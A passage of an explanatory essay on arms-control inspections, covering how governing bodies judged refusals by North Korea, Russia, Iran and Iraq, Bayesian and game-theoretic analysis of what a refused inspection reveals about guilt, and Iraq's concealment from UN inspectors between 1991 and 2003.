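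Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and, as countermeasures, withheld its own data and later its notifications about missile movements. Without inspections or Russian data, its assessment of Russia's warhead numbers became less favourable. For 2024, the U.S. State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. It had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits, and it still did not find that Russia had broken them.

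The department said it was uncertain because information was missing and because Russia had been close to the limit. If Russia had last declared 1,200 warheads, the same refusal would still have been a breach, but it would have left much less doubt about whether Russia was within the limit. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Iran: co-operation or undeclared material?

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, after years of argument over traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. DW reported that 19 of the board's 35 members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, 11 members abstained and two did not vote.

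The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) bases its operative finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities". The board therefore condemned Iran for poor co-operation with the investigation into undeclared material, rather than for hiding it.

The board had stronger material. In the preamble it noted the conclusion of Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places. It also noted that these places had belonged to a structured, undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran's agreement requires it to declare such material, so the board could probably have based a finding of non-compliance on this alone, but used it as background instead. One likely reason is that the hidden work was mostly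 decades old, whereas the obstruction was recent and Iran could still correct it by answering the questions.

Denied access was only a small part of that obstruction. The board complained mainly that Iran had cleaned up locations, given explanations that were not technically credible, and failed to say where material and contaminated equipment had gone. A government can defeat an inspection in these ways even after letting inspectors in. Iran's conduct would have been much harder to deal with if the board had needed a refused visit to make its finding.

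The board also made a finding of inability to verify under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, the same clause it had used for North Korea in 1993. The IAEA couldn't determine whether the material from the three places had been used up, had been mixed with declared material, or was still outside inspection. It also couldn't account for some of the uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000. As with North Korea, the board did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon.

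In 1993 the IAEA board reported North Korea to the Security Council at once. With Iran, it put off deciding when to send the report and what to include. The statute requires a report but sets no deadline, and a year later the board still had not sent one, although UN sanctions had meanwhile returned by a separate route. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which the board adopted by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, promises only to "stand ready" to address the matter.

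By then the dispute also covered uranium that Iran had declared, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA could not check this uranium for a year after the June 2025 bombing, and the board treated this as part of Iran's continued failure to remedy its non-compliance. This complaint is simpler than the one about the old sites because Iran itself had declared the uranium. The board also stressed that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement unilaterally.

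Formal findings have a poor record of getting inspectors in. Iran answered the June 2025 resolution by announcing a new enrichment site. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that after another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Russia suspended New START three weeks after the American finding. North Korea did suspend its withdrawal from the NPT a month after resolution 825, but it was also negotiating directly with the United States, and it never opened the two sites. These governments might have done the same without any finding. Still, a governing body that makes a finding should expect less access afterwards, at least for a while.

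### What each finding needs as proof

A governing body can establish a procedural breach from the agreement and the correspondence, without knowing anything about the site. The parties usually argue over the excuse. North Korea relied on the military character of its sites, and Russia on a loosely worded exemption clause. Obstruction like Iran's is harder to prove, because someone with technical knowledge has to show that the state's answers were not credible.

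A finding that inspectors cannot verify compliance requires evidence about what the inspectors know. Lack of access is enough to support it, but a finding on that basis alone would apply equally to a plant that inspectors couldn't reach because of fighting, and would give the Security Council almost no information. The finding is more useful when inspectors can identify what they can't account for and how access would help. In North Korea, they couldn't account for the waste that should have matched the plutonium they sampled, or the plutonium that should have matched the waste. In Russia's case, the last declared warhead count was only one below the treaty limit, so inspectors couldn't rule out a small increase that would exceed it.

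Proving a substantive violation requires evidence other than the refusal itself. Samples, records or captured equipment can show that a state kept undeclared material, but showing that the material was for a weapon requires further evidence. Neither the IAEA's board nor the State Department treated a refusal as proof of what inspectors would have found, even when they deeply distrusted the government involved.

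## How much refusal reveals about guilt

Violators often refuse inspections, but parties with nothing to hide sometimes refuse too. The strength of a refusal as evidence of a substantive violation therefore depends on how much more often violators refuse.

### Bayes' rule for a refused inspection

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a refusal, it is:

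P(violation | refusal) = P(refusal | violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(refusal)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a violation given that the party refused. P(violation) is the *prior*, the probability assigned to a violation before the party answered the request. P(refusal) is the overall probability of refusal, whether or not the party is in violation.

To illustrate the formula, suppose inspectors request access from 1,000 parties, of which 100 (10%) are violators. Violators refuse 60% of the time and compliant parties refuse 5% of the time. These rates are invented because inspections of suspected sites are too rare to provide real ones. Then 60 violators and 45 compliant parties refuse, so the probability of a violation after a refusal is 60/105, or about 57%.

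Now suppose compliant parties refuse 30% of the time, perhaps because the inspections expose more of their secrets. The same 60 violators refuse, but so do 270 compliant parties. The probability of a violation after a refusal is now 60 out of 330, or about 18%.

Violators refused 60% of the time in both cases. An official who suspects a government because it refused, as a guilty one would, has considered only that rate. The official would be equally suspicious in both cases, and in the second would be wrong about four times out of five.

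*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) states the rule in terms of odds, which makes it simpler to use. The odds after a refusal equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often violators refuse than compliant parties do. In the first case the ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%, as before. If both groups refuse equally often, the ratio is 1 and the refusal changes nothing, which Milgrom calls a neutral signal.

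The table gives the probability of a violation after a refusal for three priors.

| Violators refuse | Compliant parties refuse | Likelihood ratio | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 60% | 5% | 12 | 11% | 57% | 92% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 23% | 77% | 97% |

The prior probability of a violation matters at least as much as the refusal. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", a refusal meets it for a party with a 10% prior only if violators are more than 9 times as likely to refuse as compliant parties, and for a party with a 1% prior only if they are more than 99 times as likely. In North Korea's case, the samples and satellite pictures had already raised the prior. If a country picked at random had refused in the same way, a violation would have been much less likely.

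Repeated refusals also add less evidence than they seem to. The owner of a secret paint plant who turns inspectors away in March to protect the paint will turn them away in April for the same reason. Multiplying 12 by 12 would wrongly treat the two refusals as independent evidence. A new refusal is informative only if something relevant, such as the terms of access, has changed since the last one.

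### Rules change who refuses

Refusal rates depend on the rules, because parties respond to them. Suppose an agreement adds a penalty for refusing, and this cuts the refusal rate from 60% to 30% among violators and from 5% to 1% among compliant parties. Out of 1,000 requests, 30 violators and 9 compliant parties now refuse. The likelihood ratio is 30, and the probability of a violation after a refusal rises from 57% to about 77%. A governing body that kept using the old figure would underestimate how likely a refusing party is to be a violator.

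The penalty has also led more violators to admit inspectors, 70 of the 100 instead of 40. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often inspectors catch the violators they visit. If they catch 90%, they now catch 63 instead of 36, and only 7 violators get a clean report instead of 4. But if they catch half, 35 get a clean report instead of 20. Giving a violator a clean report is arguably worse than being refused, because a refusal at least draws attention.

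Letting inspectors in is therefore a little less reassuring under the penalty. The chance that a party that does so is a violator, before the inspectors look at anything, rises from about 4.5% to about 7.3%. All these figures assume 100 violators with or without the penalty, although the penalty might deter some of them by making cheating riskier.

### The argument that silence means the worst

So far the refusal rates have been assumptions. Economists have tried to derive them, and their argument implies that compliant parties should never refuse, so a refusal identifies a violator.

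Milgrom illustrated the argument with a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns a bigger commission the more the customer buys. The salesman may conceal facts but not misreport them. In equilibrium (when each side does the best it can given what the other does), the customer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing fact is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year.

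Suppose ten governments are suspected of hiding plutonium, and their actual stocks are zero, one, two and so on up to nine kilograms. Each knows its own amount, outsiders know only the range, and outsiders treat a government more harshly the more plutonium they think it has. If all ten refuse inspection, outsiders assume each has the average, 4.5 kilograms. That overstates the stock of the government with none, so it lets the inspectors in. The average among the other nine is now 5 kilograms, which overstates the stock of the government with one, so it lets them in too. This continues until only the government with nine kilograms has no reason to accept inspection, and outsiders can infer its stock from its refusal. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

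The argument assumes, as Milgrom states, that communication is costless and that the customer can detect any withholding. Inspections always burden the host, if only with a few days of disruption. Withholding is easy to detect when a guard shuts a gate, but harder when a government says that fighting has made the road impassable. The argument also rules out misreporting, which for inspections means assuming that inspectors can't be fooled. That is optimistic if the host has had months to clean the building.

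Two more assumptions are less obvious. The first is that the salesman always wants the customer to think the product is good, so they agree on which facts are good news. The second is that the customer can do nothing worse with the facts than decline to buy. This second assumption may not hold for a government, because the people who learn what is inside its buildings may be planning to bomb them.

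People don't always read silence as the theory predicts, even in a laboratory. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), volunteers played a game in which a sender could choose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate.

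A governing body is unlikely to get repeated feedback. It may see one serious refusal in a decade and never find out what was in the building, as happened with the two sites at Nyongbyon. That is a reason to distrust its intuitions about refusals, but the experiment doesn't show that governments are too trusting, because its receivers were too generous in a setting where silence really was a bad sign. Extreme scepticism would be a mistake where innocent parties have good reasons to refuse, and three models describe such reasons in detail.

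### Ambiguity as a deterrent

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a small power that might want outsiders to be unsure whether it is armed. A big power known to have advanced weapons must decide whether to attack.

The big power's leader is one of three types, and only the leader knows which. A dove never attacks and a hawk always does. An opportunist would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one with a normal government. The small power's government is usually normal but has a small chance of being "crazy", which here means that it values the weapons more and might, for example, share them with terrorists, not that it is irrational.

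The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Once it knows whether the programme worked, it decides whether to admit inspectors. The inspectors cost very little and never make mistakes. They announce publicly whether the small power is armed, but they can't tell whether its government is crazy. Then the big power decides whether to attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how the opportunist thinks. Suppose the big power gains 1 from an attack and loses 5 from fighting an armed country. It loses 1 if it leaves weapons with a normal government and 20 if it leaves them with a crazy one. The chance that the government is crazy is 10%.

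- If the country is unarmed, attacking gains 1 and holding back gains nothing, so the opportunist attacks.
- If the country is armed and could be either type, attacking loses 4. Holding back loses 2.9 on average, so the opportunist holds back.
- If the country is armed and the opportunist is sure it is crazy, attacking still loses 4 but holding back loses 20, so the opportunist attacks.

An unarmed country therefore has a good reason to refuse inspection, since a clean report would invite an attack. An armed country may refuse too, because the big power might take a display of weapons as a sign that its government is crazy. Baliga and Sjöström defend this inference by arguing that a crazy government gains more than others from keeping its weapons without being attacked, and so has more to gain by revealing them if that would prevent an attack. In the resulting equilibrium, no country admits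 inspectors. Since armed and unarmed countries refuse equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a refusal is not evidence of whether a country is armed.

The model also has an equilibrium with full disclosure, in which armed countries admit inspectors to show that they can defend themselves, and unarmed ones refuse because a visit would only cost them money. A refusal then proves that the country has no weapons, which is the opposite of its usual meaning. It doesn't prove good behaviour, because in this equilibrium every small power tries to get weapons and the unarmed ones are those whose programmes failed.

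For some values of the costs and probabilities there is a third equilibrium, in which the meaning of a refusal depends on what the big power said beforehand. Opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, because only they would use the answer. Hawks and doves have already made up their minds, so they send a conciliatory message to discourage the small power from arming. After a tough message, the small power tries to arm and admits inspectors only if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, it refuses inspections whether or not it has armed. The equilibrium fails if there are too many hawks relative to doves, because the small power would then stop believing conciliatory messages.

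This argument assumes that the big power can't commit itself to leaving an unarmed country alone, and that the danger from a crazy government is large compared with the losses from fighting. If that danger is small, showing weapons always makes an attack less likely, and Baliga and Sjöström find that full disclosure is the only equilibrium. Unravelling then returns, but because armed countries are the ones that gain from disclosure, refusal implies that a country has no weapons.

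They conclude that forcing inspections on weak countries can increase arming. If doubt about whether a country is armed already protects it, the country has less need for an expensive weapon. When weapons are fairly expensive, but not so expensive that the country would never build them, every type of big power can be better off without inspections. However, without inspections, some opportunists attack countries that turn out to be armed, which is bad for both sides.

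The model fits a weak state that has a powerful enemy and faces inspectors who publish what they find. It applies much less to a party that nobody is thinking of attacking, or to one whose neighbours would be relieved by a clean report. The model also doesn't include a treaty, so in it refusing breaks no promise and carries no penalty.

### A party that would sooner be attacked than inspected

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, reverse the big power's motives, so that it wants to attack only if there is a bomb. This is closer to the usual worry about inspections, and it should help the innocent, who can now avoid an attack by allowing an inspection.

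The first country can build a bomb, not build one, or not build one and open its facilities to prove it. If it keeps them closed, the second country receives an intelligence report, which is right with a known probability, and decides whether to attack. The second country doesn't know how much an inspection would harm the first country's government. A government that would suffer little harm would open its facilities if the alternative were a certain attack, but one that would be badly humiliated at home or abroad would prefer even an undeserved attack.

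The high-cost government never admits inspectors, whether or not it has built a bomb. In equilibrium it builds some of the time, so outsiders can't be sure whether it has a bomb. If the second country knew that such governments never built bombs, it would never attack them, and they could build safely. It would always attack if it knew that they always built, and then they would do better not to build.

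In a worked example, 90% of governments are high-cost and the intelligence is right 80% of the time. The low-cost governments allow inspection, while the high-cost ones all refuse, and 82% of those refusing are building a bomb. The second country always attacks if the intelligence indicates a bomb. It still attacks 37.5% of the time when the intelligence correctly indicates that a refuser has no bomb. An innocent government that refuses therefore has a 50% chance of being attacked.

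Refusal is only weak evidence of guilt in the example, raising the probability that a government is building a bomb from about 74% to 82%. Every builder refuses, but so do about 62% of the governments that aren't building, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. The high initial probability also helps explain the attacks on innocent governments. After a refusal and a reassuring intelligence report, the probability of a bomb is still about 53%, because so many refusers are guilty and the report is wrong one time in five.

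Better intelligence makes refusal even less informative. When the intelligence is accurate enough, even governments for which an inspection would be only a minor burden refuse it, because they are unlikely to be attacked by mistake. If accuracy in the example rises from 80% to 95%, the formulas of Jelnov and colleagues imply that every government refuses, and the share of refusers building a bomb falls from 82% to about 6%. The second country never attacks after a reassuring report and attacks about 90% of the time after an alarming one, so an innocent refuser's risk of attack falls from 50% to about 4.5%.

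These results depend on there being a government that would rather be attacked than inspected. Such governments are probably rare if an attack means an invasion, but the model assumes a limited strike on weapons facilities, which a regime can expect to survive. It is easy to believe that some innocent governments would accept milder punishments, such as sanctions or a condemnatory resolution, rather than admit inspectors.

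Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, add a type of government they call a *provocateur*. A provocateur without a bomb refuses inspection because it hopes to be attacked, since an unjustified attack would win it support at home and abroad. In this version, the second country may attack an innocent refuser even after its nearly perfect intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb. It suspects that the refuser is an ordinary government, which would have allowed the inspection if it were innocent.

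### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments most often say they refuse inspections to protect unrelated secrets, but neither of these explanations depends on such secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a model around these secrets, in which one state could arm and the other wants to monitor it.

In each round, the monitoring state can offer to settle the two states' disputes or take some costly action, such as a strike, an invasion or an arms build-up. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If the other state accepts, it then decides whether to invest secretly in new weapons. The investment may or may not succeed. The monitoring state may detect the investment, and is more likely to if the other state is open. But openness may also reveal things that would help the monitoring state in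 a war, such as the weak points of a base, which creates a *transparency–security trade-off*.

An agreement has to pass two tests. The state that could arm must expect cheating to be a bad bet. If the small discount for waiting until the next round is ignored, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the other state would gain by becoming armed, compared with its position if caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses it even if the programme succeeds, because new weapons become known at once.

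With a 10% chance of success, a reward of 10, a gain of 60 from being armed and a programme cost of 1, the right side is 5, and the condition holds if the chance of detection is at least 44%. If the gain from being armed is 100 instead of 60, the chance of detection must be at least 89%.

The other test sets an upper limit on monitoring, which can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that happens once inspections are intrusive enough to detect more than 70% of cheating. Any detection rate between 44% and 70% would then work for the first weapon, but no rate would work for the more valuable one, because inspections that catch enough cheating would put the host in danger. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement with imperfect monitoring, however tempting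 it was to cheat.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that a government could do quickly at any of its many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit the bases. Equipment with civilian uses is even harder to monitor, because inspectors must look more closely to tell a violation from ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree.

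How much a refusal reveals also depends on the host country. An open country with a free press and civilian-owned plants has few secrets near the equipment that inspectors want to see. In a closed country where the army runs the plants and also protects the regime, the same visit might expose the condition of the armed forces, corruption, or dissent among officers.

The paper's historical cases support the idea that compliant states refuse inspections for these reasons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its air and land forces because it feared that inspectors would discover how weak they were. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow the regime. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on missile inspections in the early 1980s, when both thought that effective inspections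 would expose too much. They succeeded in 1987 with procedures that exposed less. For example, a sensor at one type of factory could check whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

The model explains why states don't reach agreements, but it is incomplete as a theory of refusal. In the model, a state without an agreement goes on to arm, so no refuser stays innocent permanently. The model does include states that refuse an unsafe agreement but would have kept a safe one. Such a state has a real fear of exploitation before it has built anything, so an observer can't infer from its refusal that it already has something to hide.

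The key assumption is that the monitoring state can't commit to ignoring what it learns. An international inspectorate with strict confidentiality rules would weaken that assumption, but only if the host believes the inspectors don't also work for its enemies.

### Telling strong refusals from weak ones

A governing body can't observe a likelihood ratio, but it can often change the request to make the answer more informative. In the case where 60 violators and 270 compliant parties refuse, only 18% of refusals come from violators. Suppose most of the compliant refusers are protecting secret equipment, and the inspectors offer to let refusers cover equipment if the team can take one sample and test it for banned material. If 225 of the 270 accept and the violators all refuse because the sample would expose them, then 60 of the remaining 105 refusers are violators. Refusal now indicates a 57%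 probability of a violation, and the inspectors have not entered any building against the host's wishes.

An offer to meet a government's objection to inspection tests its motives only if the offer removes the real objection. North Korea's rejection of Blix's offer to protect its military secrets was more suspicious than its original refusal. But the rejection was probably weaker evidence of guilt than it would have been if secrecy had been the only objection, because the offer did nothing about North Korea's fear of further demands. Even its refusal to admit inspectors to declared nuclear plants is not conclusive, since a government leaving the treaty in anger might have done the same whether or not it had hidden anything.

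A refusal reveals little about guilt unless a violator would fear the inspection. If a host expects a short tour to find nothing, it may as well allow the tour, guilty or not. Suppose violators refuse such a visit 6% of the time and compliant parties 5% of the time. If the prior probability of a violation is 10%, a refusal raises it to only about 12%. Refusing sampling that would almost certainly detect traces of any undeclared plutonium is much more incriminating, as long as the host knows how sensitive the tests are.

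Comparable cases help estimate the other half of the ratio, which is how often innocent parties refuse. Drug regulators and anti-doping officials deal with thousands of factories and athletes, so they can see how seldom ordinary ones turn an inspector away. Arms inspectors deal with a handful of governments and rarely learn the truth afterwards, so any single number they give for an innocent government's chance of refusing is a guess. A governing body would do better to work with a range. If it thinks the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 12 and the prior probability of a violation is 10%, then the probability after a refusal is between 18% and 57%, which is a good reason to investigate further but a poor basis for a verdict.

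Refusal is weakest as evidence when the host fears an attack, when a rival may see the results, when secrets are kept near the equipment to be inspected, or when the regime's standing depends on defying outsiders. Many of the governments that others most suspect of cheating fit this description. A secretive military regime may well be more likely to cheat than an open democracy, but it also has more innocent reasons to refuse, so its refusal should raise suspicion less. If an open country with civilian-owned plants refused a narrow, confidential inspection by neutral experts, that would be much more surprising, and much stronger evidence that something was wrong.

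## What refusals turned out to hide: Iraq and other cases

Outsiders rarely learn what was in a building that a government closed to inspectors. Iraq is the main exception, because the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, searched the country, questioned its leaders and captured recordings of their meetings. In 1991 Iraq's obstruction hid a nuclear weapons programme. By the late 1990s it mostly hid other things, but foreign officials still took it as a sign of hidden weapons programmes.

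Iraq had to accept inspectors because it lost the 1991 Gulf War. Security Council resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms that April, banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Sanctions would stay until Iraq had disarmed. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) called this "coercive disarmament, not an arms control accord", so Iraq is an imperfect guide to agreements that governments join by choice.

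### 1991 to 1995: hiding real weapons work

Iraq obstructed nuclear inspectors twice in 1991, and both times it was hiding evidence of a violation. On 28 June Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military site at Fallujah while lorries drove out of another exit. The inspectors chased the lorries and, despite warning shots from the guards, photographed calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium. In early July Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme. That September inspectors found documents about nuclear weapons work in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for four days to stop them leaving with the papers.

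Iraq's policy at the time was to admit only what inspectors already knew. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, gave that instruction to the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, according to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*. In 1991 Iraq also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with records that could have proved the destruction. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the damage this did to Iraq with the damage from invading Kuwait, according to *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

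Even without the weapons, Iraq had a lot to hide. It used a cover story to conceal a biological weapons plant at Al Hakam until 1995. Security officers loaded nuclear documents into a railway carriage and shuttled it between Baghdad and western Iraq. At the centrifuge laboratory in Rashdiya, staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable uranium. In the early years, UNSCOM routinely gave 24 hours' notice of its visits, which let the Iraqis take material away and bring it back afterwards.

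Iraq's motive for the deceptions seems to have changed before its behaviour did. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, first assumed that Saddam wanted to restart it later. By 1993 he had decided that the deceptions were more a reaction to foreign pressure, since inspectors had taken away most of the machinery.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to the UN. Iraq rushed to disclose whatever he might reveal, and steered inspectors to boxes of weapons documents on his chicken farm, as though he alone had hidden them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, which suggested that somebody had just thrown dirt over them. Pauly recounts that the CIA later concluded the handover was a real attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, though, it made Iraq look like a very good liar, because the papers and Iraq's new admissions revealed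 biological weapons work that the UN hadn't suspected.

### 1996 to 1998: palaces and security offices

UNSCOM concluded that the highest levels of the regime had run the deception, so it began inspecting places connected with senior figures and looking for documents instead of weapons. This was a sensible response to four years of lies, but it took inspectors to the places that Iraq had the strongest innocent reasons to close.

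According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors were now asking to enter Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization, which had helped hide weapons material and also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had put its own people on inspection teams.

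Former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that security officers had orders to conceal papers about Saddam's family, prisoners, human rights abuses and war plans, and that military industry managers hid illegal purchases of conventional weapons. One former official said Saddam kept inspectors out of a Ba'th Party headquarters in late 1998 because he believed they could pinpoint his location for American bombers.

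Some of the obstruction did concern chemical weapons. On 18 July 1998 inspectors waited more than an hour at the gate of Iraqi Air Force headquarters. Inside they found a document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s, which mattered because they were trying to account for Iraq's munitions. Iraqi officials first agreed to let them copy it, then seized it from the chief inspector's hands because they feared Iran would use it to claim compensation. A court imprisoned the brigadier who had failed to hide it in time, and Saddam set up a committee to purge other records of the old programmes. An observer who guessed that Iraq was hiding something about chemical weapons would have been right, but the document recorded weapons fired a decade earlier.

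Inspectors got into the palaces once, under special rules that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed in February 1998. The rules covered eight presidential sites and had diplomats accompany the teams. The inspectors went that spring and found no banned weapons, but the Iraqis had removed documents and computers first. A government hiding weapons would have done the same, so the visits did little to show whether Iraq had any.

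Iraq suspended co-operation on 5 August 1998 and stopped all of UNSCOM's work on 31 October. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM reported that Iraq's conduct still prevented progress. The inspectors left in mid-December, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that the breakdowns "probably would have occurred whether or not Iraq retained WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). If so, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the obstruction of 1998 was almost no evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

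### What the Security Council made of it

The Security Council treated obstruction as an offence from the start. In August 1991 resolution 707 called Iraq's failures to co-operate a "material breach". In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend its own obligations. Here the other side's obligation was to observe the ceasefire, so the phrase carried a threat of war. The Council passed at least five more resolutions about Iraq's obstruction between June 1996 and November 1998. In December 1999 resolution 1284 replaced the inspectorate, UNSCOM, with UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years.

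Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, was the most demanding. It declared Iraq already in material breach, citing in particular its failure to co-operate with inspectors, but offered it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to declare its weapons programmes in full. It also had to give inspectors immediate access to any place they chose, including underground areas and the palaces, and let them interview anyone in private.

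The resolution also established that false statements or omissions in the declaration, and failure to co-operate fully, would be a further material breach. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, by then head of the IAEA, were to report any interference at once, and the Council would then meet to consider the situation. The Council also reminded Iraq that it had repeatedly warned of "serious consequences".

Under these rules, a procedural breach was enough for a finding against Iraq, even without proof that it possessed any banned weapons. The Council left open what would follow. The United States and Britain argued that a further breach revived the permission to use force that the Council had given before the 1991 war. France, Russia and China thought the Council would have to decide again, and it never authorised the invasion. Governments also disagreed about what counted as a further breach. The resolution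 joins a bad declaration and a failure to co-operate with the word "and", which suggests that both were necessary, but in December 2002 the United States said that the omissions in Iraq's declaration were already a breach.

The demand for a complete declaration was harder for Iraq to meet than it looked. In *WMD Inspections in Iraq*, Clawson (2002) described a common view in Washington that September that Iraq had to demonstrate it had disarmed, and that inspectors had no obligation to find hidden weapons. He noted that international experts had found none of Iraq's nine earlier declarations coherent and consistent. This burden is reasonable for a government that controls the evidence, but Iraq had burned much of the evidence in 1991, so by 2002 it could have been telling the truth and still failed the test.

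### How officials read obstruction as proof

Coe and Vaynman report that senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be resisting to protect the regime. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They based these conclusions almost entirely on presumption, and the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them because Iraq was good at concealment.

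In a later review of its mistake, the CIA conceded that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed, and that its statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate" (quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing*, 2012). The analysts had good reason to be suspicious at first, because Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years. But they were wrong to keep treating new obstruction as strong evidence after inspectors had moved from weapons plants to Saddam Hussein's homes and bodyguards.

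From November 2002 Iraq gave the inspectors far more access, including to palaces and security offices that had been closed to them. Saddam told his officers to co-operate completely, and the Republican Guard was to hold an "open house" day or night. By 18 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before. Inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but they did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres. This was a real violation, and Iraq began destroying the missiles. Iraq was still slow to accept private interviews with scientists, and Blix wanted more answers about the past.

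This hardly changed the official American view. Just before UNMOVIC started work, Vice President Dick Cheney had called such inspections "at best useless". In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council pictures of what he said were decontamination trucks at a suspected chemical weapons site. They were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen up close there, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that defectors, not inspectors, had made the important discoveries.

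A commentary from the Washington Institute, a think tank, warned against accepting "incomplete and delayed semicompliance", a fair worry given Iraq's record. Clawson, who worked at the same institute, had gone further before the inspectors returned. He took it for granted that Iraq was hiding something, and listed as one danger of inspections that they might find little, which would weaken support for long-term monitoring.

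Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. An official who becomes more suspicious when Iraq refuses an inspection, but no less suspicious when it agrees, is miscalculating. The probability of a violation before a request is an average of the probabilities after refusal and after access, weighted by how likely each response is, so if refusal raises it, access must lower it. If an official thinks it 80% likely that Iraq has weapons, expects it to refuse half the time, and would raise the estimate to 90% after a refusal, then access must lower the estimate to 70%, even before inspectors have looked at anything.

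An official could have stayed fairly suspicious without any such mistake. If the official again started at 80% and thought a guilty Iraq had a 50% chance of getting through all the inspections undetected, a clean result would lower the probability of guilt only to 67%. To get it down to 20%, the official would have to believe that a guilty Iraq had about a 6% chance of escaping detection. People who thought the inspectors were easy to fool were therefore bound to learn little from them. But they should have learned something, and by March 2003 the inspectors had checked many of the sites that had worried foreign intelligence agencies.

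The same kind of reasoning misled Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the Iraqi minister who ran military industry. He knew a great deal about the old programmes and had heard Saddam tell his ministers that Iraq had nothing for inspectors to find. But President Bush seemed so certain that Huwaysh began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something.

The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Saddam had stocks of banned weapons in 2003, though it left open the possibility of a few weapons of no military significance. American troops later found nearly 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were left over from before 1991.

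### Why obstruct inspectors with so little to hide?

Researchers have offered several explanations, and each relies on a different kind of evidence.

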